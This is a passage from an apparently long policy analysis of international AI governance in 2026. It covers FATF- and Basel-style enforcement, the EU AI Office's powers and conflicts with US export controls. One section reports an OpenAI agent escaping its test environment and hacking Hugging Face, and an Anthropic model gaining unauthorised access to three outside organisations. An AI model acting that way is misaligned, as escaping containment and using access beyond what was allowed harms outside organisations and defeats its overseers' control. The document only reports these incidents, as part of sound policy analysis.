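### Who counts as trusted

Nobody at Evian published a definition of a trusted nation. Governments could choose members by alliance, democracy, security practice or export controls, and each criterion gives a different list. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore are hard cases because they matter to AI but are not treaty allies of the United States.

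| Criterion | UAE | India | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | No treaty, but it hosts US forces | No treaty; close US defence ties, but many Russian weapons | No treaty, but close US defence ties |
| Democracy | No; hereditary rulers | Yes; competitive national elections | Partly; it holds elections, but one party has governed since 1959 |
| Testing and security practice | Outside the institute network; G42 has published a safety framework | Outside the institute network | A founding member of the network, with published work on testing |
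| Export controls | Outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international group on sensitive exports | A member of the Wassenaar Arrangement | Outside it, but with its own controls; a busy trading hub through which chips could reach China |

If members had to be democracies, India would qualify and Singapore might not, although Singapore has done far more work on testing frontier models. If they had to be treaty allies, neither would qualify. Choosing members by their security practices would be the fairest way to share a model like Mythos 5, because recipients need to stop others from stealing or misusing it. But a well-run autocracy could qualify and then use the model to spy on its own citizens.

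The United States has tried to draw up such a list before. In January 2025 the Biden administration divided the world into three groups for exports of AI chips. Eighteen close allies and partners, including every other G7 member, faced few limits, while countries such as China faced a near-ban. All other countries had a cap, including the UAE, India, Singapore and Poland, even though Poland belongs to both NATO and the EU. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply.

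The June 2026 order against Anthropic, by contrast, treated every foreign country alike. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called it "baffling", partly because the administration had been loosening controls on chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The EU objected that security measures should not discriminate against trusted partners (Euronews, 2026), but it could not point to any agreed test that it had passed.

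A single list of trusted nations would probably be a mistake, because the coalition's tasks need different members. Work on test methods needs countries with skilled testers, so it should include Singapore. Chip controls need the countries that make or trade chips, whatever their form of government. Countries with access to restricted models need good security and should offer some assurance that their governments will not use the models against their own people. The case for including the UAE is weakest for this task. Separate lists would also make it harder for the United States to use a dispute over one task to exclude an ally from the others.

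## How a coalition of states could enforce its standards

On 1 July 2026 Brookings argued that G7 governments should accept the AI companies' offer of common standards, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that they are enforceable. Its two models were the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes rules for banks.

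Both models support the second condition much better than the first. Governments run the FATF, and the Basel Committee's members are central banks and bank supervisors. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, the public can comment on a draft standard, normally for 90 days, but the members then decide by consensus. A coalition that copied either body would therefore have to add a role for civil society. In *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), T7, a group of think tanks that advises the G7, similarly asked for the Hiroshima Process to include peer review and wide participation by developers, the organisations that use their systems, and civil society.

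### The Financial Action Task Force: reviewing and listing countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has 40 recommendations on matters such as checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious payments, and it relies on governments to put them into law. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone.

Enforcement starts with peer review. Experts from other countries check whether a country's laws match the recommendations, then use 11 outcomes to judge whether the laws work in practice. A review takes more than a year and ends in a public report, according to FinIntegrity (2026). G7 members are reviewed too, and two days after the Evian lunch, FATF (2026) announced that it had adopted its latest report on Canada.

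A bad report can lead to closer scrutiny. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* lists several triggers, including falling short on 20 or more recommendations or scoring "low" on at least six of the 11 outcomes. The country then has a year to improve before the FATF may name it publicly. If the country makes too little progress, the FATF draws up an action plan with it and requires a high-level political commitment to carry out the plan.

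The FATF updates two public lists three times a year. Countries that are working through an action plan go on the "grey list", and the FATF does not ask anyone to apply extra checks to them. The blacklist is for the most serious cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks all countries to apply extra checks to business with these three and calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as closing branches of North Korean banks, according to *International cooperation* (2026) from Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA. Most countries with serious weaknesses go on the grey list, so Brookings overstates the penalty when it writes that failing to comply with the FATF "meant blacklisting".

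The FATF's grey list still harms listed countries because banks and investors consult it. On 30 October 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime agency told American banks to consider the updated lists when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A bank may decide that customers in a listed country are not worth the cost of checking them, although the FATF discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers.

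Economists disagree about how much grey-listing costs a country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that it cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, using data from 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Some of the earlier studies it reviews found little or no effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira, 2026) estimated that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and that countries recovered only 40% to 70% of this after leaving the list. The newer estimate covers only the added effect of formal listing, so it would miss some of the damage if investors had already pulled back during the evaluation. Even so, it is a large cost for a list that imposes no formal restrictions.

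The pressure works better on some governments than on others. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the grey list in October 2026 after carrying out reforms. Haiti has been working on its plan since June 2021 but has missed every deadline, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). Iran has left most of its plan undone since 2016, despite the countermeasures.

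Researchers suggested using this method for AI well before Evian. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an organisation that could monitor countries' AI rules much as the FATF monitors their financial rules. It added that future regulations might limit access to powerful AI in countries with inadequate governance. For a frontier cyber test, reviewers could check whether a country's law requires the test and whether developers there have taken it.

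Listing would be harder in AI than in finance because the coalition might have to list countries its members depend on. In finance, the countries with the largest banking centres can put pressure on countries that need their banks, and no G7 member was on the grey list in June 2026. In AI, the rules of the United States and China matter most because most frontier developers are there. If Italy and Japan helped to list the United States, they would be warning their own companies about models those companies depend on. Listing would put more pressure on a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which needs American chips.

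### The Basel Committee: turning agreed rules into national law

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of rich countries, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed. Their announcement, in the Bank for International Settlements' *CB Governors of the Group-of-Ten countries and of Switzerland* (1975), is dated 12 February 1975. Brookings wrongly writes that G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 financial crisis. After 2008 the existing committee wrote a new set of rules, Basel III, and the leaders of the G20, not the G7, endorsed the core of those rules in November 2010.

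By 2008 the committee's members had worked together for more than three decades, and many of them already had legal power over banks at home. A new AI coalition would have neither advantage. Most of the institutes in today's testing network cannot order a company to do anything.

The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force. Its members agree on a minimum standard and a deadline, and each then writes the standard into its own country's rules, so a bank that falls short has to answer to its national supervisor. In 1988, for example, the committee agreed that by the end of 1992 banks should hold capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, worth at least 8% of their assets weighted by risk. According to the committee, virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted the rule, including many that were not members.

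Since 2012 the members have also checked each other's rules. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes a process that takes about a year:

1. The country compares its own rules with the Basel standard.
2. Experts from other members look for differences, with two people covering each part.
3. They estimate how much each difference changes the figures that banks report, using a sample that normally holds at least 60% of the relevant banking assets.
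4. They discuss the findings with the country and propose grades. The country can still correct its rules before a cut-off date.
5. Separate reviewers examine the draft, and the full committee approves and publishes it.

The Basel Committee's grades are mild. In December 2025 it found British rules on stable funding "largely compliant", one notch below the top, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). Two months earlier it had renamed its second-lowest grade from "materially non-compliant" to "partially non-compliant". But giving countries the chance to fix a rule before the cut-off seems to work. The committee reports that many countries brought their rules closer to the standard during the reviews of 2012 to 2016.

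An AI coalition could usefully borrow the committee's test of what counts as a binding rule. The rule must be public, banks and supervisors must treat it as binding, and courts should be likely to uphold it. The Hiroshima code is public but would fail the other two requirements. The voluntary testing framework under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 would also fail those two, and the White House had not published it by September.

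The Basel reviewers compare rules and do not verify what banks do, although the committee runs separate studies of how banks calculate their figures. A similar review for AI could give a country full marks for a testing law that its developers ignored. The FATF's method is better here because it also grades whether the laws work.

The committee also cannot make a large member hurry. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the last part of Basel III until January 2027 to wait for "greater clarity" about American plans, according to GlobalCapital's *UK is wise to be a follower on regulation*. The European Union delayed its rules on banks' trading until the same month. It also gave banks until 2032, instead of 2028, to fully apply a limit on how far their own risk models can reduce their capital, according to Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework*. Freshfields' *Basel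 III Endgame Take Two* reports that American regulators then produced a proposal that one official said "includes modest deviations" from what the committee had agreed in 2017. AI regulators will probably wait for Washington too, since bank regulators still do after 50 years of practice.

### When a developer would comply

The FATF and the Basel Committee put pressure on governments. A coalition could put pressure on AI developers more directly by keeping models that fail its standard out of its members' markets. Whether this works depends largely on how much of a developer's profit comes from those markets.

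Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $1 billion in profit in its first year, before the cost of meeting the coalition's standard. Meeting the standard would cost $200 million in tests, extra safeguards and delayed sales. If the developer refuses and the members bar the model, the developer loses the profit it would have made in their countries. These numbers are invented.

| Members' share of the profit | Loss if a ban is certain | Expected loss if a ban is 50% likely | What the developer does |
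|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $50 million | Refuses in both cases |
| 30% | $300 million | $150 million | Complies only if a ban is certain |
| 50% | $500 million | $250 million | Complies in both cases |
| 80% | $800 million | $400 million | Complies in both cases |

The developer complies when its expected loss from a ban is more than $200 million. If a ban is certain, more than 20% of the developer's profit must come from member countries for it to comply, and this rises to more than 40% if a ban is 50% likely. In general, the members' share of profit must exceed 20% divided by the probability of a ban.

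American membership could easily decide whether the coalition succeeds. If the United States provided half of the profit and the other members 30%, the coalition would be in the last row with the United States and in the second row without it. Without the United States, the other members could succeed only if the developer was fairly sure that they would carry out their threat.

A smaller developer whose model would earn only $150 million worldwide would not pay $200 million to comply, even if the coalition covered the whole market. It would withdraw the model, and a larger competitor might take its customers. The coalition could avoid this by paying for some of the tests or by making the requirements cheaper to meet for models with fewer dangerous abilities.

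A developer might also sell a compliant version of its model in member states and a version with weaker safeguards everywhere else. The compliant version would limit misuse by customers in member states, but it would not stop a hacker abroad from using the weaker version against them. To prevent this, members could require the developer to meet the standard wherever it sold the model, though governments outside the coalition would probably object.

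### What a ban would cost the members

Most G7 members buy frontier models rather than make them, so a ban would hurt their own companies and public services as well as the developer. Suppose a ban in the example would cost users in the member countries $600 million in lost productivity and weaker cyber defences, and the members value the harm it prevents at $400 million. They would lose $200 million overall by carrying out their threat.

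If the developer puts the chance of a ban at only 10%, its expected loss is $100 million even when the coalition's members make up its entire market, so it refuses to comply. Once the chance falls below 20%, no market share is large enough to change that, so recruiting more members does not help.

The members are in a much stronger position if they can buy a similar model from another developer. If a compliant competitor offered one almost as good, a ban might cost users in member states only $100 million, well below the $400 million in harm prevented. The threat of a ban would then be credible, and the developer would risk losing its customers permanently. A coalition therefore has a good reason to want several capable developers, apart from any wish to support national companies.

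A lighter penalty would also be easier to carry out. Members could bar only the new model and leave the developer's older ones on sale, so users would lose only the new model's improvements. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, for example, its customers could still use its older models. Members could also refuse to buy a non-compliant model for government use. But these penalties would cost the developer less, so it would have less reason to comply.

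Members might also carry out a ban that loses them money, because developers would then take their next threat more seriously. But each member would be tempted to leave the ban to the others. A country that kept the model on sale while its neighbours banned it would have more productive companies than they would, and could avoid a quarrel with the US government. The members could reduce this temptation by agreeing in advance that they will all ban any model that fails a test, although each would then have less control over its own market.

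### Where the comparison with finance fails

The financial rules cover thousands of banks, few of which are hard to replace. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so they are easier to monitor than banks but harder to punish. Peer review would also be more political. A review of French rules for frontier developers would largely be a review of how France treats Mistral, and the French government would have good reason to defend the company.

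The tests also change much faster than bank rules. Basel II took almost six years to prepare. The committee agreed its final Basel III reforms in 2017 and began reviewing how members had adopted the new risk calculations in 2025. Hassabis wants to update frontier tests about every three months. If a peer review took a year, as a Basel review does, developers would be using tests about four versions newer than the ones it covered by the time it was published. A coalition could partly avoid this by reviewing what changes more slowly, such as whether a country's law requires testing and whether its testers are competent and independent.

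Another difficulty is that a frontier test has to keep at least its questions secret. A bank, by contrast, can read the capital rule it has to meet, and the Basel reviewers do not count a rule as binding unless it is public. A coalition could let security-cleared reviewers from several countries inspect the test questions, which would be more convincing than having one government keep the whole test to itself.

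For monitoring how people use AI after training, *Beyond Training* (2026) finds the rules against money laundering a closer precedent than drug or aviation safety. Criminals can switch to informal transfers or cryptocurrency, and the paper argues that the rules withstand this only because countries have built ways to coordinate. That is a good argument for coordination over models that companies run on their own servers, since a user blocked in one country could turn to a provider in another. The comparison is weakest for models that people can download, because a hacker who has downloaded a model no longer needs the developer, while a money launderer usually has to bring the money back to a bank to spend it.

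A ban also puts little pressure on a developer that gives its model away. In the example, a company that earned only $50 million in the member countries would lose at most that amount, far less than the cost of complying. Members could still stop their cloud companies from hosting the model and their banks and hospitals from using it. This would reduce accidents and careless use but do little to stop criminals.

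Both financial bodies also include China, so Chinese officials help write the standards and other members review China's rules. The coalition proposed at Evian would leave China out. It could bar Chinese models from its markets but could not expect China to accept its reviewers. Checking what a rival state trains in secret would also require technical methods that bank inspectors do not have.

### Accepting each other's test results

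Mutual recognition requires less of governments. Each member accepts the results of tests carried out in other member countries, so developers do not have to repeat them. Members can keep different laws and do not have to punish anyone.

One essay in *G7 France*, a collection for the Evian summit, proposed that G7 leaders accept each other's pre-deployment assessments of high-risk AI agents. The leaders did not include the idea in the documents they issued.

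In the example above, the members use a ban to make refusing more expensive, but they could also make complying cheaper through mutual recognition of tests. Suppose that $90 million of the developer's $200 million goes on six national tests at $15 million each. If all six countries accepted one test, complying would cost $125 million. If a ban were certain, the members would then need to account for only 12.5% of the developer's profit instead of 20%. Even without a ban, some developers might take the test because customers wanted to see the result. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) makes a similar case for certification, in which an accredited outside body confirms that a system meets a standard. It argues that certified systems gain easier access to foreign markets, and that regulators with different laws can rely on the same certificate.

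The main danger is that developers will choose the easiest tester. If Canada gave a model ten attempts at a hacking task and Italy gave it one, a developer that wanted a reassuring result would go to Italy, and every other member would have to accept that result. According to the essay in *G7 France*, countries have no agreed standards for evaluating AI agents before release, so members would first need to agree on minimum methods. The best-practice guidance from the network of AI safety institutes is a sensible starting point, but it would need more exact requirements before one country could safely rely on another's results.

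Members would also have to check the testing institutes, and the Basel method would suit this quite well. Experts from other countries could repeat a sample of each institute's tests and publish a grade, and members could stop recognising the results of an institute that did badly. Members should look closely at each institute's independence, since the American testing centre, for example, has the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

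A coalition would need more than a signed agreement to enforce its standards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries' AI governance, sensibly lists signed cooperation agreements, joint investigations and rulings on foreign providers as three separate items. Testers would need a secure way to share results and a legal right to pass on a company's confidential information.

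Under mutual recognition, each government would still make the hardest decision, which is how to respond to a bad test result. If the United States found that a model could break into a power company's network, Germany and Japan could both accept the finding, but Germany might keep the model off its market while Japan allowed sales to approved customers. This would appeal to governments that want to keep control of their own markets. But a developer would have little to fear from a bad result if no member was willing to act on it.

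## Common standards and national control after Evian

The European Union can act on a bad test result without a coalition. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose AI models, fine them and keep their models off the EU market. Regulatory sovereignty is therefore a problem for any shared standard, because a coalition would have to fit its standards around EU law or persuade the EU to change it. Technological sovereignty is a separate problem. Most of the developers are American, so a US government order can cut off Europe's access to a model even though the EU regulates it.

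### What the EU can demand from a developer

The EU's rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere or offers the model for free, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

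Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity:

1. The Commission can demand documents and information, such as technical documentation and reports on a model's risks (Article 91 of the AI Act).
2. It can test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk (Article 92).
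3. It can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access for its own tests to the source code, the model weights and the computers that host the model, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the testers tried. The developer must also remove any technical constraint that would seriously impede the evaluation. American and British testers have to negotiate for this kind of access.

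A developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, while Christoph estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could owe more than €9 billion. The same 3% ceiling applies to refusing to supply information or access, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, which reproduces the current legal text. Christoph wrongly gives a lower maximum of 1% for those refusals. If the ceiling for refusals were lower, a developer might find it cheaper to hide a bad test result than to disclose it.

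Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the Commission finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This may be its most useful power over frontier developers, because a model could be obsolete by the time an ordinary case ended.

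The Commission has few people to do this work. Its AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 outside experts helps, but the office will probably have to choose a few cases and rely on other developers to learn from them.

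### The first cases

The first cases concern two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

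On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

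The companies have a serious legal defence. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But the act also requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's case is probably stronger for any model that was already on sale in Europe when the test went wrong. If the exemption covers tests of all other models, the EU will have little control over a model in the months before its release, when its developer may know least about what it can do.

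A quick fine is unlikely. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's first year of enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, when it opened several investigations but issued no fines. The Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The Commission could close the AI cases faster by accepting commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, for example on how they isolate models during tests, and making them legally binding. This would also give other governments specific terms to copy.

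### Why Washington resists

The US government's reaction to the X fine shows how it might respond. Later in December 2025, it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the platform law, from entering the country. The Next Web reports that Washington has increasingly treated European technology rules as a trade issue. The US government also rejected global AI governance outright at the Delhi summit.

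Some good arguments support the American position. Most frontier developers are American, so the costs of a European rule fall mainly on companies whose employees and owners can't vote in Europe. Inspections could also make a model's weights easier to steal, because if ten governments each held a copy, a foreign intelligence service could target whichever had the weakest security. The EU requires its outside experts to follow security protocols, but it would do better to inspect the weights on the developer's own computers whenever it can.

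Europe's main argument is that a model can harm people in Europe wherever its developer is based. If a model helped a criminal shut down a hospital in Lyon, French patients would suffer and the French government would have to respond. American testing is voluntary, so it is not a substitute for European enforcement. The EU would take a large risk if it gave up its powers in return for American test results, because Washington could stop providing them at any time.

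The two sides are closer than this suggests. The EU has agreed to cut back parts of the AI Act to help its companies compete, but kept its powers over general-purpose models. A workable compromise would be for the EU to accept American test results as evidence while keeping its power to repeat the tests.

### Losing a model by order

The June order against Anthropic turned technological sovereignty from a theoretical concern into a practical one. Britain, one of America's closest allies, spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to a source close to the talks cited in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some of the roughly 200 organisations given an earlier preview of Mythos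 kept their access.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer. Anthropic first showed what Mythos could do in April, and 30 members of the European Parliament called in May for ENISA to have access. Anthropic proposed an arrangement late that month. The two sides then spent months negotiating its scope, and the American restriction added to the delay, according to Techzine. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, for defensive purposes only. It had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

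IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission had promised to secure access to Mythos, if necessary, once its new powers began. Access came about five weeks after the powers began. They may have helped, but the arrangement was voluntary, and the Commission has not said whether it resulted from pressure. Neither side has said which configuration of the model ENISA received. A version with stronger safeguards could make Mythos look less dangerous than it is.

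By then Anthropic had already released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test it before release, although similar American organisations did, according to a Financial Times report relayed by ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This is consistent with the Trump administration's request, withdrawn in October, that developers not share new models with the institute, but Anthropic may have had its own reasons. Allies that rely on American models therefore depend on decisions by the companies as well as the US government.

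### Would a shared body make allies less dependent?

Smaller states could gain a lot from shared standards. A country that buys American models today has to accept whatever tests the developer or the US government chose to run. With a seat on a standards body, it could see the test results and help decide which dangers to test for. Developers would also be less likely to skip a small market because its separate rules made it too expensive to serve. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that conflicting national rules raise companies' compliance costs and create uncertainty about who is liable. Christoph adds that regulators elsewhere could build on the EU's findings if it publishes them in a form they can use.

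This argument works better for regulatory sovereignty than for technological sovereignty. A vote on how to test Fable 5 would not have brought it back in June. To reduce technological dependence, the standards would also have to limit when a member may cut the others off. Members could agree, for example, to give notice and reasons, and to exempt hospitals and cyber defenders from cutoffs. No executive at Evian is known to have proposed this.

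Critics fear that a US-led body would make dependence a permanent policy. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that whoever sets the tests, risk levels and conditions of access will hold much of the power in AI, and that the trusted partners scheme would rank America's allies. A government that wanted to stay in the top rank might hesitate to fine an American company. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that decisions about who may use a model are moving out of open politics and into national security, where parliaments and the public have less influence.

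The United States already has this leverage, however, and used it in June without any international body. A new body would reduce American discretion if it had published criteria and a right of appeal, but if it only gave advice and Washington kept the final decision, it would make that discretion look more legitimate. An advisory body could also make it harder for allies to adopt different tests later, once they had written American ones into their laws. So whether a US-led body is good for allies depends mostly on how it makes decisions, which the companies described less than any other part of the proposal.

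Governments can pursue both cooperation and independence, and Bitter, of the G7 Research Group, found that the other members intend to do so. President Macron of France, for example, asked for wider access to Mythos while wanting Europe to build its own models. This is a sensible way to negotiate, though Al Majalla calls it a paradox. A government with a decent alternative can refuse bad terms, and the United States has more reason to keep access dependable if its customers could go elsewhere. However, the two aims compete for money and skilled people, and a hospital that has built its systems around an American model will not switch easily.

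### Chatham House's alternative to the G7

Two days after the summit, Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) proposed that the six members other than the United States stop relying on the G7 for their most important work. It accepted that the G7's economies are still large enough to be influential, but argued that the group can use that influence only if its members share core values, trust each other and can discuss any subject. It said none of these conditions had held since President Trump returned to office.

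The Evian summit supports the last part of this argument. According to Chatham House, France left off the agenda every subject on which the United States would not engage or was likely to take a position the others could not accept, including climate change, the future of world trade and broad governance of digital technology. That choice helps explain why the leaders adopted no declaration on AI.

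Chatham House proposes a permanent alliance of market economies without the United States or China. It would build on the growing ties between the EU and the CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries. Of the six governments, France, Germany and Italy belong to the EU, and Britain, Canada and Japan belong to the CPTPP. Singapore and Australia, which also test advanced AI models, are in the CPTPP too. Chatham House admits that the alliance would not be easy to create. It also suggests that France could have acted at Evian without any new institution, by publishing separate declarations with the other five governments and the guest countries and not asking the United States to sign.

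The proposal is for economic cooperation in general, and it suits some parts of AI policy better than others. Members of the alliance could agree on test methods, share inspectors and recognise each other's results without an American veto, and they could negotiate from a common position. But the alliance would include few frontier developers and none of the chipmakers of Taiwan and South Korea. Its main leverage over American companies would be the threat of a ban, which would be hard to make credible.

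The six also disagree among themselves. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and refused to sign the Paris statement that the others supported. Agreement on binding rules would be easier without the United States, but not guaranteed. An alliance would be most likely to survive if it began with shared testing and left market bans to each member.

### What allies have built since June

Bitter writes that G7 members are directing hundreds of billions of dollars towards independence from the United States, citing the EU's InvestAI, France's PROQCIMA, Britain's ProQure and Italy's signature of the Volta Declaration. This overstates the response to the June order, because some of the biggest plans are older. The Commission announced InvestAI in February 2025 with a target of €200 billion of investment, mostly private. Of this, €20 billion was for "gigafactories", computing centres with about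 100,000 advanced AI chips each. PROQCIMA dates from 2024 and aims to develop quantum computers, which cannot replace a frontier AI model.

It is unclear how much money allies have spent on independence since June 2026, rather than only announced or planned to spend. The official steps since then have been more modest.

| Step | What it adds | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI, July 2026 | Better coordination of Europe's defences against AI-assisted attacks | The need for American models to find software flaws |
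| ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | European testers' own knowledge of what the models can do | The companies' control over access |
| Nordic-Baltic statement on digital sovereignty, November 2026 | Closer cooperation on buying cloud connectivity and protecting undersea cables | The lack of a regional frontier developer |

Presenting the action plan in July, Virkkunen said the EU must "harness and focus existing capabilities" (European Commission, 2026). This is a reasonable way to prepare for attacks, but it does not build a European model. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reported that the Nordic and Baltic ministers said their region relied too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services. The ministers' plans mostly concern the infrastructure that AI runs on.

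Even the largest of these programmes would close only part of the gap. The gigafactories would let European companies train and run large models at home, so nobody in Washington could simply switch those models off. But Al Majalla points out that the gigafactories would still need chips from American companies such as Nvidia or from vulnerable Asian supply chains, along with cheap energy and skilled developers.

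Buying chips made outside the United States would not fully solve the problem, because the foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology (Cremean, 2026). A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence before it goes to a customer in Germany. The American government could not easily disable chips already running in Europe, but it could block their replacements, and a computing centre that cannot buy new chips falls behind within a few years.

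Europe has some leverage through ASML's chipmaking machines, but so far the United States has had more success in directing it. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) recounts how Washington pressured the Netherlands to stop exporting the most advanced machines to China, against ASML's wishes, and later sought controls on parts from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf.

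For many everyday uses, allies can already gain independence more cheaply by running an open-weight model themselves, such as one of Mistral's or Z.ai's, which will keep working whatever the US government decides. In June, this would have protected an ordinary business, but not an agency that needed the best available model to find security flaws before attackers did.

### A test that Brussels demands and Washington forbids

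The two kinds of sovereignty could conflict in a single case. Suppose an American company sells a frontier model in Europe, and the Commission asks for the full record of a hacking test, including the code the model wrote to break into a power company's network. The US Commerce Department then says the company needs a licence to send the record abroad, and refuses to grant one. No court appears to have decided a case like this. The United States could probably block the transfer of the record, and the EU would probably decide whether the company could keep selling the model in Europe.

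European law requires the company to hand over the record. The AI Act has no general exception for documents that a foreign government wants to keep secret, so a refusal could lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

American law requires the company to keep the record in the United States or face criminal and civil penalties. The legal basis would probably be stronger than it was for the June order, because a file of working attack code is information that leaves the country, while answering a prompt is doubtful as an export. Lawfare notes that American companies may already need a licence to share certain biological information with foreign experts, even when those experts are in San Francisco. Getting a licence can take a month or more, while developers try to finish their tests in weeks.

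No treaty gives either law priority, and no court has authority over both governments. The company cannot obey both orders. It would almost certainly obey the American one, because its executives and computers are mostly in the United States.

The company could then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, and a company that withheld a document under threat of prosecution has a much better excuse than one that hid a bad result. The nearest precedent involves a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary that ended an Iranian bank's contracts after the United States imposed sanctions on Iran. The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. In *Judgment in Case C-124/20* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the bank could rely on this law, but that enforcing it must not cause a company disproportionate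 economic loss.

The Blocking Statute itself would do little to help the Commission. It covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex, as Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions* (2022) explains, and those concern sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran. The EU could add American export controls on AI to the list, as it added further Iran sanctions in 2018. But the statute protects European companies and residents, so it might not apply to the American parent company that holds the record.

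The United States would have weak grounds to object to the principle. In a 1987 case involving the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court said that a foreign law against disclosure does not stop an American court from ordering a company to produce evidence.

The Commission's best response would be to stop asking for the American record and run its own hacking test under Article 92. The ordinary version of the model might block the most dangerous requests, but the Commission can demand the same access employees have and require the company to remove constraints that would impede the test. With Anthropic's June models, the sale of Fable 5 in Europe would probably have allowed the Commission to test the capabilities of Mythos 5, because they were the same model with different safeguards.

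Washington could respond by forbidding all foreign access to the model, as it did in June. The company would then have to withdraw it from Europe. The Commission could still punish earlier breaches, but it would have no claim to a later model that the company never offered there. The United States can therefore limit the reach of the Commission's strong legal powers by deciding which models Europeans can buy.

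| Question | Who decides | Under which law |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Commission see the American test record? | The US government | US export controls |
| Does the company pay a fine for withholding it? | The Commission, then the EU's Court of Justice | Article 101 of the AI Act |
| May the company keep selling the model in Europe? | The Commission | Article 93, or interim measures in an emergency |
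| Can the company offer Europeans the model at all? | The US government, if its courts allow the order | US export controls |

The governments could prevent most of this with a fairly small agreement. The United States could issue a standing licence that lets American developers give named allied regulators test records and access to models. In return, the regulators could promise to protect the material and use it only for safety. The EU could keep its law, and the United States would not have to accept a foreign regulator's judgment. But Washington could revoke the licence as easily as it had granted it, unless it also made a binding agreement not to.

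## July to September 2026: the United Nations, China and the call for an international body

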